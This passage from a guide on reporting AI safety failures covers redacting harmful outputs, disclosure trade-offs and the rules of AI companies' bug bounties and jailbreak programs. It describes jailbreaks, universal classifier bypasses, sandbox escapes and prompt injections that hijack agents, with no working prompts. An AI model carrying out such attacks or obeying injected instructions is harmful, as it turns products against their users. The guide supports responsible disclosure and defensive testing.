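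A reporter can already use FLARE-AI as a checklist. Anyone can download a finished report without sending it and then copy its contents into the provider's own form or an email.

### Why unverified reports cost everyone

An AI tool can write a convincing bug report in seconds, but a person may need an hour to find out that it is wrong. If every report takes an hour to check and one in four is valid, the team spends four hours for each real finding. If one in twenty is valid, it spends twenty hours while the real findings wait in the queue.

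Several software security programs have cut back under this pressure. Curl, a widely used free tool for transferring data, had paid for bug reports since 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on 31 January to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting".

GitHub (2026) kept its bounty but restructured it for reports made from 27 July. The public program now pays $10,000 for a critical finding, while an invitation-only program for researchers with a good record pays $30,000 or more. To reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports, GitHub also limits researchers without a track record to four initial submissions, and an unchecked report uses up one of them.

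Google went furthest when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty program on 1 October, after invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. The pause does not affect reports already in the queue or those in the program's supply-chain category. TechRadar writes that the pause will last until the end of the year, but Google promised only an update in the first quarter of 2027.

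Even correct reports can add to a provider's workload if they duplicate others. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that its security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. A reporter can help by checking public discussions and the provider's list of known issues before submitting.

These programs deal with flaws in code, and there are no comparable figures for reports of harmful chatbot answers. But safety reports can go through the same platforms, and they may take longer to check because the analyst has to repeat each test several times. Ng reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, received 22% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. HackerOne now verifies researchers' identities and uses AI agents to close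 clear-cut cases such as spam and duplicates. An AI agent may therefore be the first to read a report, which is another reason to put the specific facts at the top.

### What providers accept from AI, and how to use it

Providers mostly object to unchecked claims rather than to the use of AI. Anthropic may close false or theoretical reports from AI or automated scanners as "Not Applicable", and it requires researchers to validate every vulnerability and supply a working demonstration. GitHub has "no problem" with AI tools but holds the researcher accountable for the report's accuracy.

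CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) described a ban in March on AI-generated submissions to an open-source program, but in the statement it quotes, Google demands higher-quality proof. A complete ban would also have excluded useful work. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections in curl.

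In the crisis-help example, AI could safely help with mechanical work such as putting the logs in order, calculating the intervals, translating the report or pointing out a missing step. The researcher should still run the test and read all 40 replies personally. With thousands of replies, an AI grader may be the only practical option, but the researcher should then grade a random sample by hand and report how often the AI's grades matched.

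Language models tend to fill gaps with plausible details that can be hard to spot in a report. Before sending an AI-edited draft, the researcher should trace every number to a saved log, compare every quoted rule with the provider's page, and repeat the written steps in a new session. The researcher should remove anything they can't confirm, even a confident explanation of the cause.

AI-written fixes need the same caution. TechRadar reports a test by the security company 1Password in which 49.3% of AI-generated patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. An outsider can't test a fix for a hosted model, so it is better to leave out a suggested fix than to include one an AI tool made up.

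If a researcher uses another company's chatbot to edit the report, pasting in an unpublished jailbreak, private data or harmful outputs discloses them to that company and may trigger its safeguards. The chatbot can improve the wording with only a description of the test and the counts. The researcher can add a line such as "I used an AI tool to edit the text and checked every result myself" so that the analyst knows who is responsible for the report.

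## Showing the failure without spreading the harmful output

A reporter has to convince readers that a model produced something harmful, but every copy of the harmful text could reach someone who would use it. The reporter can usually convince readers and limit this risk by showing different material to the provider's safety team, trusted reviewers and the public. These groups need to check different things, and few of them need the full output.

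### What each audience needs

The provider's safety team has to reproduce the failure, so it needs the exact prompt, the settings and how often they trigger it. It rarely needs a copy of the output, because it can generate a new one or find the original in its logs.

Trusted reviewers check a claim but can't fix the system. They include auditors, conference peer reviewers and coordinators such as CERT/CC. They have no access to the provider's logs, so they need the test procedure, the complete count of runs and enough outputs to grade some themselves. Katie Moussouris was in this position when she reviewed Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5.

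The public needs to know which product fails, in what circumstances and how strong the evidence is. For example, people who confide in a chatbot should know that it may stop offering crisis help in long conversations, but they have no use for the 40-message script used to demonstrate this.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests recommends similar limits on disclosure. It supports publishing the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations. Detailed methods and fully worked-out threats should stay within trusted networks, and details of a specific vulnerability should go only to those who need them to act, such as the developer or a government agency. Information should be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that it won't help people who would misuse it or draw their attention. The Forum's member companies have an interest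 in keeping weaknesses private, and the brief covers only biology, but the same three levels of sharing suit other dangerous subjects.

### The private report

If a jailbreak has made a chatbot start giving instructions for a weapon, the reporter has to include the prompt, because the analyst can't reproduce the failure without it. To show the output, the reporter should take the following steps in order and stop as soon as the provider has enough information.

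1. Describe the output instead of attaching it. For example: "The answer named specific materials and began numbered instructions. I stopped it after the first step." The analyst learns the subject, how specific the answer was and how far it went.

2. Cite the conversation or request identifier. This points to the provider's own copy, so the reporter doesn't have to send another. Providers may delete logs after a time, so it is best to report promptly and leave the conversation in the account until the provider has found it. A "share" link is not a safe substitute, because it usually opens the conversation to anyone who has the address.

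3. Give a redacted extract. The reporter keeps the words that show the safeguard failed and replaces dangerous details with labels such as "[quantity removed]". The Forum suggests the same for sample test questions, where an author might remove the name of a virus. The extract should state how much is missing. It is important to delete the text and not just cover it, because a black box drawn over words in a PDF often leaves them underneath for anyone to copy.

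4. Send the full text only if the provider asks for it, and only through a channel the provider names. The first message can simply mention that the reporter has the full output and ask where to send it.

Redaction makes a claim harder to check, so it is worth doing only where the text could cause harm. In the crisis-help example, the reporter can attach all 40 replies in full, because a sympathetic message that omits a crisis line doesn't teach anyone how to do something dangerous.

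A provider can also reduce how much dangerous text circulates by choosing the test questions itself. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (version of 16 March 2026), accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions that they may not disclose. Testers don't have to write such questions, and Anthropic already knows what they asked.

### Encryption, storage and deletion

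Web forms with encrypted connections and most email services protect a report in transit, but the companies that store it can usually still read it. A reporter who has to send a dangerous output should therefore encrypt the file itself. Some providers publish a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a file that only the provider can decrypt. If there is no key, the reporter should ask the safety team how to send the file, because an unexpected encrypted attachment may look like malware and go unopened.

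The reporter should keep a list of everyone who holds a copy, including any second tester. If the report goes through a bounty platform, the platform's staff may also have access. The reporter should store their own copy on an encrypted disk, outside any folder that syncs to a cloud service. FLARE-AI lets people generate and download a report without storing anything on its server. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of flaw reports could become a target for attackers looking for unfixed weaknesses.

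The easiest time to set a deletion date is when saving the file. A sensible date is soon after the provider confirms that it can reproduce the failure, or after any dispute about the finding ends. The reporter then deletes the harmful outputs, including backups and the second tester's copy, but keeps the dates, counts and identifiers.

A reporter can delete their copy of a harmful output and still show which file they sent if they keep its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and the provider keeps the full output. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), a study of prompt injection against AI agents, records a hash of its attack collection with every test run. Anyone who later receives the collection can recalculate the hash and check that the tests used the same files.

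Deleting a file doesn't delete copies already sent to others. Participants in Anthropic's program agree that the company may indefinitely use, store, share or publish the data they submit for safety research, model development and related purposes. Reporters therefore need to remove anything they don't want the provider to keep before they submit a report.

### Personal data and distressing material

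The simplest way to protect personal data is to test with fictional people. If a real user passes on a conversation, the reporter should get their consent and replace names with labels such as "Person A". Removing names may not be enough, because an age, a small town and a rare illness can together identify someone. If the model reveals a private person's home address, the report can say so without repeating the address. Screenshots also tend to show the reporter's email address, location or chat history.

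Reading harmful outputs can distress the reporter, particularly if the subject is close to their own life. Someone who has lost a relative to suicide may not be the right person to grade 40 conversations about self-harm. It helps to collect no more outputs than the test needs, grade them in short sessions, and agree beforehand that any tester can stop. Disturbing images are easier to review small, blurred or in black and white. The outputs can also distress the provider's analyst, so a report that contains them should begin with a line that names the subject.

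### Levels of public detail

A publication can reveal a failure in much more or less detail. The table runs from the least revealing level to the most revealing.

| Published detail | Value to readers | Value to defenders | Value to people who would misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a failure exists | A warning, with little to judge it by | A reason to run their own tests | A hint that the product is worth trying |
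| Its category, such as self-harm or malware | Whether the failure concerns them | Which safeguard to examine | A subject to try |
| Aggregate rates | How often the failure occurred in tests | A baseline for checking a fix | The weakest system, if the rates name it |
| General type of method | Whether an ordinary user could run into it | Enough to design similar tests | A direction to work in, though often a known one |
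| Exact prompts | The means to repeat the test | A direct test of their own systems | A tool that may work at once, perhaps on several models |
| Verbatim outputs | Proof they can judge for themselves | Evidence of how accurate and specific the answers are | The harmful content itself, with no need for the model |

The order of the last two rows can be reversed. The prompt for a universal jailbreak is more dangerous than any single answer it produces, because it can produce many others. In the crisis-help example, neither the prompt nor the answer is very dangerous, though the long script still contains material about self-harm that a public summary doesn't need.

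The more finely a publication breaks down its failure rates, the more they reveal. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It gives each model an overall grade, but reports rates for each type of harm only for all the models together. Across all eight models, 11.08% of answers to plain harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% when the same requests were written as jailbreaks. The paper withholds the prompts, the code and the identity of the specific attacks.

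Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm it could do. They considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, and whether the content has a lawful purpose. They also asked how skilled the likely attackers are and whether they lack information or materials. This last question is especially useful for a reporter, because a published text helps attackers less when the hard part is obtaining the materials than when it is knowing what to do.

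Maple and colleagues made different decisions about the two most sensitive subjects. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than rates for all the models combined. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help organizations that respond to such abuse, so the team expects to publish them once it can give reliable margins of error. It can't yet, because its automated grader still makes too many mistakes and each type of harm had only 24 original prompts.

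### Harmless stand-ins

A harmless stand-in is a test request that triggers the same safeguard as a dangerous one but doesn't produce dangerous content. Antivirus programs similarly are designed to detect a harmless test file so that users can check that the programs are working. In a hosted model, a cautious classifier may block some ordinary microbiology questions. If a jailbreak gets one of them answered, the tester has found a way past the classifier, and the answer contains only textbook information.

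The result is meaningful only if the safeguard blocks the same question when it is asked plainly, so the tester should also run the plain version and report both rates.

Getting a model to answer a harmless stand-in for a dangerous question is weak proof of real harm. A safeguard that examines content may let the harmless answer through and still stop a dangerous one. The model may also answer the harmless question correctly but get the dangerous one wrong, since jailbreaking reduces accuracy by varying amounts. A provider could accurately reply that the tester had obtained only harmless information. Anthropic made a similar argument about Amazon's finding when it called the bypass "minor".

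A refusal can also give a misleading picture of a system's safety. Maple and colleagues note that some developers may train a system to recognize the form of a jailbreak and reject it even when the request inside is benign. This training is one possible reason that three of the five larger models they tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. A system that blocks a harmless stand-in may therefore have recognized only the jailbreak's form, and it might still answer a dangerous request in another form.

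Researchers can demonstrate an agent's failure in a simulated environment. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* ran every attack against imitation tools with fictitious addresses and records, so no message reached a real person. Such a test shows what an agent tried to do, but not that a commercial product would have allowed it, because the product may ask the user for confirmation first.

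A reporter can make up for much of this weakness by leaving tests of harmful requests to the provider. The reporter might write, "The stand-in got through in 18 of 20 runs, and the plain version in none. I haven't tried a harmful request." The safety team can then try one under its own controls.

### Redaction and notice in recent papers

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) showed that commercial models could reproduce long stretches of copyrighted books. The team notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. All but xAI acknowledged the notice, according to the paper. To show how close the copying was, the team released full comparisons for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain. These are good stand-ins because readers can check the copying without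 being given a protected novel.

The paper also describes its procedure openly, although the procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of the 90 days. Ahmed and colleagues considered it responsible to publish after giving notice, and thought publication would draw attention to the limits of current safeguards. Their choice is easier to defend for copied novels than it would be for weapon instructions, because copying novels mainly harms the rights of authors and publishers.

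*ADVERSA* (2026) made nearly the opposite choices after testing models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It names the general types of method that worked but withholds the exact prompts, which other researchers can request from the author. It also withholds the descriptions of two test objectives but offers summaries to verified safety researchers. The author did not notify any provider, reasoning that the general methods were already public and the study had found no new technical vulnerability.

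This reasoning is only partly convincing. If the exact wording is useful enough to attackers to justify withholding it, it would also have been useful to the three companies that could block it. It makes some sense not to fill a provider's queue with reports of familiar weaknesses, but a single message offering the prompts would have taken very little effort.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) divides its material into a public set and a restricted set. The public set has a description of the test procedure, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on what is missing. The restricted set has the full transcripts and the key that links each model to its provider. Affected providers can get the restricted set to fix and retest their systems, and peer reviewers can get it in confidence. Among these papers, this arrangement comes closest to giving each audience what it needs, but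 the public can't tell from the open material which company's product failed.

### Conference rules

Computer security and machine learning conferences have their own rules on such decisions. The 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires authors to complete an ethics field, even if they only enter "None". Authors must tell the affected companies about any vulnerability by the deadline for answering reviewers, unless the chairs grant an exception. They must also explain how they protected personal or sensitive data and discuss whether a new kind of attack could cause harm. Reviewers can treat a failure to notify as a reason for rejection, so a paper that took the approach in *ADVERSA* could be rejected there.

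USENIX required a discussion of ethics for its 2026 security symposium but only strongly encourages one for 2027. It does require an appendix on open science, in which authors list their code and data and explain anything they can't provide. They may keep material from the public because attackers could use it, but should give it to reviewers in confidence where possible. Before the paper appears, they must release whatever they safely can.

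Machine learning conferences ask for less. ICLR recommends that 2027 papers raising ethical concerns, such as potentially harmful insights, include an ethics statement of up to one page. ICML's *Research Ethics* asks authors to make a reasonable effort to identify direct risks and to explain their decisions. Authors who use personal data should also make reasonable efforts to keep people unidentifiable.

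Researchers need to take particular care when submitting to ICLR. Code they upload as supplementary material becomes public along with the paper, and a paper withdrawn after the deadline stays visible, so they can't take back unredacted prompts they have uploaded. Once discussion opens, they can instead post a link to the material in a comment that only reviewers and area chairs can see.

### The argument over withholding prompts and outputs

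The main argument for withholding a jailbreak is that publishing it saves others the work of finding it. Longpre and Appel point out that disclosure before a fix is riskier when the same flaw exists in several companies' systems. There is some evidence that people reuse published techniques and that these keep working. FAR.AI's attacks included some published techniques. Ahmed and colleagues used a jailbreak that other researchers had published in 2024, and in 2025 it still got past the initial refusals of two commercial models. Both groups were researchers, so their results show that reuse is easy but don't measure how often criminals do it or how much harm follows.

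The same evidence partly weakens the argument for withholding prompts. If prompts are that easy to reuse, withholding another well-known one protects little, though withholding a new universal jailbreak would protect more.

Withholding prompts also protects the test, because developers can train a model on published prompts and raise its score without making it much safer. Maple and colleagues cite the BenchRisk assessment, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity. Their case for secrecy concerns open-weight models, and it is stronger than it would be for hosted models because no company can repair every downloaded copy.

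The argument for full release is that readers need the underlying material to check the results. JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, requires researchers to release their attack material with a submission so that others can repeat the test. Mistakes in this field are common enough to justify the concern. Like the tests that Souly and colleagues examined, Maple and colleagues' own automated graders overestimated harm, because they tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. The team found the problem by comparing the graders' judgments with those of people, which a reader who has only the final percentages can't do.

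Supporters of release also expect it to pressure providers. Ahmed and colleagues' experience gives this view limited support, because their procedure still worked on at least one system after private notice and a 90-day wait. But the 2024 jailbreak they used had been public for even longer, so publication had not led to a complete fix either. Neither result shows how quickly the companies would have acted under the other approach.

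Experts disagree about the middle levels of detail as well. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many want researchers to publish the techniques they use to draw more capability out of a model, but too few agreed for the Forum to recommend it. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the general principle or the number of hours spent. Some experts also want more openness when a test concludes that a model can't do something dangerous, because such a result gives attackers less to use and a mistake in it could falsely reassure people.

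Controlled access is meant to satisfy both sides, but whether it does depends on who controls the access. A member organization of MLCommons has reviewed the benchmark's attack code, which is a real but not fully independent check. Anyone who wants the prompts from *ADVERSA* has to ask its author. Participants in Anthropic's program may not show a jailbreak to anyone outside it without the company's permission, even after Anthropic has resolved the problem. A researcher who wants outside review or publication should read those terms before joining.

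Withholding the harmful output from a private report is a minor problem, because the provider can run the test itself. It is a bigger problem when a researcher publicly accuses a company of a failure or ranks several companies, because readers then have to trust the researcher's grading. In that case, the researcher should ask a named outside reviewer to grade a random sample of the full outputs, and publish how often their grades agree.

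## Reporting through a bug bounty

A bug bounty pays for a report only if the finding is within its scope, and AI companies run several programs with similar names but different scopes. OpenAI, for example, runs a Security Bug Bounty, a Safety Bug Bounty and a Bio Bounty. Security bounties pay for flaws in code and infrastructure. Abuse bounties pay for ways to turn an AI product against people, such as hijacking an agent. Jailbreak programs pay for getting past a model's safeguards on a particular dangerous subject, and researchers must apply to take part. Many safety failures, probably including the missing crisis help, fit none of these programs.

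### Security bounties

OpenAI announced higher security rewards on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security reports that a critical vulnerability in a core product, such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. OpenAI had already raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. The November change mostly helps people with less exceptional findings, because the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

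The old rewards were low. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, the security firm Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that let outsiders read private chats. Bonuses now multiply the base reward by 1.30 if the affected feature is new, by 1.15 if the report is of high quality, and by a further factor that depends on the researcher's record in the program. OpenAI's largest example works out as

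$$100{,}000 \times 1.30 \times 1.15 \times 1.15 = 171{,}925$$

where the total implies the last factor, 1.15 for the top loyalty tier. The same factors turn $30,000 into about $51,577. That is the amount Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, which would previously have earned $6,500. Both totals are OpenAI's illustrations, and a newcomer's first report will probably earn less. But even a newcomer can get the quality bonus by including a demonstration that OpenAI's engineers can reproduce.

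OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules, in the November 2025 copy, exclude the content of prompts and answers unless it has a security effect that the company can verify directly. This exclusion appears under a heading in capitals with an instruction to stop and not skim, which suggests that people often overlook it. ChatGPT, for example, can run Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Running code there is intended, but escaping would be a serious vulnerability. Anyone who thinks they have escaped must include system information that shows where the code ran, because a model can also make up output that looks like it came from a real computer.

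Anthropic (2026) moved its vulnerability reporting into a public bounty on HackerOne on 7 May 2026. The bounty covers infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations, which the company asks people to report by email. If two people report the same vulnerability, only the first report that Anthropic can reproduce earns a reward. Several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn a single reward. The only amount given in the rules themselves is a discretionary $100 for minor cases, such as a report that leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation.

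It helps to read Anthropic's notes on Claude Code, its coding agent, before testing it. Claude Code normally asks the user for permission to run a command. In May 2026 Anthropic was already working on a general fix for ways around this prompt and expected to close many new reports of them as duplicates. If a user lets the agent accept its own edits automatically, Anthropic holds the user responsible when other software on the machine runs a file that the agent has changed. This doesn't count as a vulnerability under the bounty, even though it could cause real damage.

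Both companies restrict publication. OpenAI requires researchers to keep a vulnerability confidential until its security team authorizes release, which the team aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Researchers still need authorization if the team misses that target. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it gives written confirmation. It sets no target date for this, but promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organizations.

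### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's abuse bounty, open to the public since 25 March 2026, accepts reports of issues that could cause real harm but are not security vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, it pays up to $7,500 for a high-severity, consistently reproducible issue, and the report must recommend clear steps to fix it. The products in scope include the Atlas browser, Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services.

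The main category covers agents. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, agents performing forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, and other harmful agent actions if the report shows plausible and material harm. The remaining categories, which mainly protect the company, cover answers that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason, and ways to evade account bans or controls against automated use.

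OpenAI's bounty requires a hijacking to succeed in at least 50% of attempts, which makes triage easier because an analyst will usually see it happen within a few tries. But an injection that succeeds less often can still be dangerous, because an attacker can use it on many people. If 10,000 assistants read a web page with a hidden instruction that works 10% of the time, the instruction hijacks about 1,000 of them. A researcher who finds such an injection should still report it to OpenAI, even though it doesn't meet the bounty's threshold.

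OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine. The announcement also excludes general bypasses of its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. A researcher could argue that a bypass with such an effect should qualify, but the plain exclusion of jailbreaks comes first, so it would be unwise to count on a reward.

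OpenAI may also pay, case by case, for flaws that create a direct path to user harm, if there are specific steps to correct them. This is the crisis-help report's best chance of earning a bounty. Retraining the model to behave better in long conversations is hardly a specific step, but adding a separate crisis notice to the app whenever a classifier detects a mention of self-harm might be. But according to ITPro, an attacker must also be able to abuse the issue to cause material harm, and the crisis-help failure involves no attacker. OpenAI also says that it wants to reward bug fixes and can't reward requests for general product improvements.

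OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams sort submissions together and may move a report from one public program to the other, which could affect the reward. An agent that leaks a user's email may do as much harm as a code flaw that exposes the same email, yet the highest safety reward is $7,500, while the base reward for a critical security flaw is $30,000. OpenAI wants the report in the security program if the reporter obtained data or functions beyond the account's permissions, so the reporter should say exactly what access the attack gave.

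### Google's AI program and its case against paying for jailbreaks

Google launched a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. Its general program for product abuse had covered AI since 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* explains that an issue belongs in the AI program if interaction with a generative system is integral to the issue. The reporter must verify the finding and show the threat in plain language.

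The reward depends on both the attack and the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists a top base reward of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Google Search or the Gemini app. A similar attack on a standard product, such as the coding agent Jules, earns up to $15,000. An attack that leaks sensitive data earns up to $15,000 on either kind of product and up to $10,000 on Google's other AI integrations. Multipliers can raise the top reward to $30,000. A single panel decides whether a report counts as an abuse or security issue and pays whichever reward is higher, so researchers don't lose money by choosing the wrong label.

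Both articles list prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, but Google rewards reports of leaked data, which attackers often obtain through prompt injection. Google probably bases rewards on an attack's consequences. An injection that makes Gemini write something silly would earn nothing, but one that sends a victim's documents to a stranger could qualify as a data leak. A bug report should therefore start with what happened to the victim's data or account.

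Google gives two reasons for handling content problems outside its bug bounty. It runs bounties to attract and promptly reward reports of security and abuse issues, and it doesn't think this format suits problems with a model's answers. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) adds that the feedback tool inside each product records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and plan long-term training across the whole model.

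The practical reason explains why Google wants people to use the feedback tool, but it doesn't justify refusing to pay them. Google could number each feedback report and let researchers submit that number to the bounty. The point about format is stronger, because a language model can give a bad answer in endless ways, and paying for each would reward people for collecting variations of one weakness. If Google trained its next model on thousands of reports, it would also have trouble telling which one led to an improvement. OpenAI gives a similar reason in its security rules, where it says model safety issues aren't individual bugs and often need substantial research.

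OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for jailbreaks if the target is narrow enough. They choose the questions in advance, require a single technique that gets the model to answer many of them, and decide who may try. Google's objection is convincing against an open offer to pay for any harmful answer, but it doesn't rule out a program like this.

Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* already excluded many weak jailbreak reports because the same results were available without the AI product. Under them, an answer to a harmful question is out of scope if the same answer is already online. Using an AI product to find a flaw in open-source software is also out of scope if public analysis tools can find the same flaw.

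### Private jailbreak programs

OpenAI's Bio Bounty rewards universal jailbreaks that get past its safeguards on biology. On 9 July, OpenAI made it a continuing program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, have an existing ChatGPT account, and sign a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI announced that the scope would be GPT-5.6 from 27 July and that it would send later changes directly to participants. It has released newer models since, so an applicant should ask which model is in scope before preparing a test.

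The program's earlier rounds show how OpenAI defines success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that would get answers to all five of its biological safety questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. Participants could test only the desktop version of Codex. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller amounts for partial success. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had ten questions and the same top prize, plus $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. The drop from ten questions to five doesn't show that the task became easier, because the questions are secret and the model and its safeguards had changed.

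Anthropic's Model Safety program (version of 16 March 2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It focuses on Constitutional Classifiers, which scan conversations using a written list of principles about what a model may and may not discuss. The jailbreak must draw out detailed answers to a confidential set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic gives participants. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy with an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about rubrics that outsiders can't see applies here, since a participant who thinks the reward is too low has no published standard to cite.

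Researchers can apply at any time. Anthropic invites those it accepts through HackerOne and gives them free access to a test version with the same classifiers as its most advanced model. They may use it only for the authorized tests. Anthropic also uses the program to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks, so a jailbreak that fails to produce an answer can still give the company useful information.

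Cyber jailbreaks have a separate route. In July 2026, when it restored access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that get around the model's safeguards against hacking. The Anthropic announcement invites security researchers to submit findings for review but doesn't name a reward. It also lists what the safeguards should block, which gives researchers a guide to what is worth submitting:

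- Fable 5 should refuse uses that mainly help attackers, such as developing ransomware, hiding malware from security software or sabotaging a power grid.
- It should also refuse high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a network during an authorized test, because Anthropic can't yet reliably identify these users.
- Low-risk requests include scanning publicly accessible systems, so getting one of these answered proves little.
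- Ordinary defensive work, such as debugging or analyzing logs, should go through. If the model refuses it, the researcher has found a false alarm.

Getting Fable 5 to reveal its system prompt doesn't count, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts. These classifiers also don't cover fraud or game cheating.

It is harder to predict how Anthropic would judge code that exploits a vulnerability. The list classes exploit development as high-risk regardless of what other models can do. But Anthropic relied on a comparison with other models when it defended itself over Amazon's report, so someone who submits such a finding should include one.

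### Earlier jailbreak challenges

Paying for jailbreaks is a recent practice. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly overstated this when it reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty for safety issues in its public models, according to its announcement of a new program. The new program offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks on high-risk subjects and let participants attack safeguards that the company hadn't yet released.

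The best public results come from a week-long challenge in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants had to get answers from a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

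The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that HackerOne calls borderline-universal, and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total, or about 18 cents per chat, excluding the cost of running the model and grading the answers.

The classifiers stopped most of the participants, but even a few failures are enough to make them unsafe, because one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with everyone else. The challenge also can't show how long a determined attacker would need, because the participants had only a week and may have been more or less skilled than people with harmful aims.

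Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum reward to $25,000 that May for a test of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept this round invitation-only to give participants timely feedback. After the round ended on 18 May, the participants moved to a new program for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or other public forums, if the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats. The current program is still meant for such reports, so it is useful to someone who finds a working jailbreak but didn't invent it.

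Other companies also organize contests. In October 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched its arena for attacking AI agents, with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading companies, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). A contest entry may not reach the company that can fix the problem, so before entering, a researcher should check whether and how soon the organizer passes successful attacks to the affected provider.

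### Matching a finding to a program

The table applies the providers' published rules to five findings. "Outside" means no public or private bounty clearly accepts the finding, so the report belongs in a feedback or support channel.

| Finding | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in the app's code shows one customer another's chats | Security Bug Bounty | Public bug bounty | A security bounty, but not the AI program if the model plays no part |
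| A web page makes an assistant forward its user's email | Safety Bug Bounty, if it works at least half the time | Public bug bounty, if the cause is a flaw in code or permissions; otherwise ask first | AI program, as a leak of sensitive data |
| A universal jailbreak draws out instructions for a biological weapon | Bio Bounty, after admission | Model Safety program, after admission | Outside |
| A jailbreak makes a model write ransomware | Outside, unless a private program covers it | Cyber jailbreak program, if the model is Fable 5 | Outside |
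| A chatbot stops offering crisis help in long conversations | Outside, unless OpenAI makes an exception | Outside | Outside |

These rules don't apply to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or xAI, which set their own. Someone who finds a failure in their products should first check the company's current rules for exclusions that mention "content", "model behavior" or "jailbreaks". The advertised reward is a poor guide because it often applies only to flaws in code. It also helps to check whether the company will pay for a report of a single bad answer or requires harm to another user's account or data, and whether the researcher must sign anything before reporting.

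### What bounties attract and what they miss

A bounty can attract far more skilled work than a company could easily hire. Anthropic's challenge drew hundreds of thousands of attempts within a week, and most participants received nothing. Paying only for success benefits the company, but it is risky for researchers who need a steady income, because they aren't paid for attempts that fail.

Reporters also get a case they can track and a team with a duty to review it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security report within three business days and to credit the researcher publicly, with the researcher's consent. OpenAI promises a detailed explanation if it lowers a report's priority. These commitments are modest, but reporters can cite them when asking what happened to a report.

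Many reports don't lead to a change. In the first year of its AI bounties, Google received over 140 reports and paid out more than $50,000, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six reports led a product team to reduce the problem, a rate similar to that of Google's wider bounty program. The rate may have changed since AI tools began writing reports.

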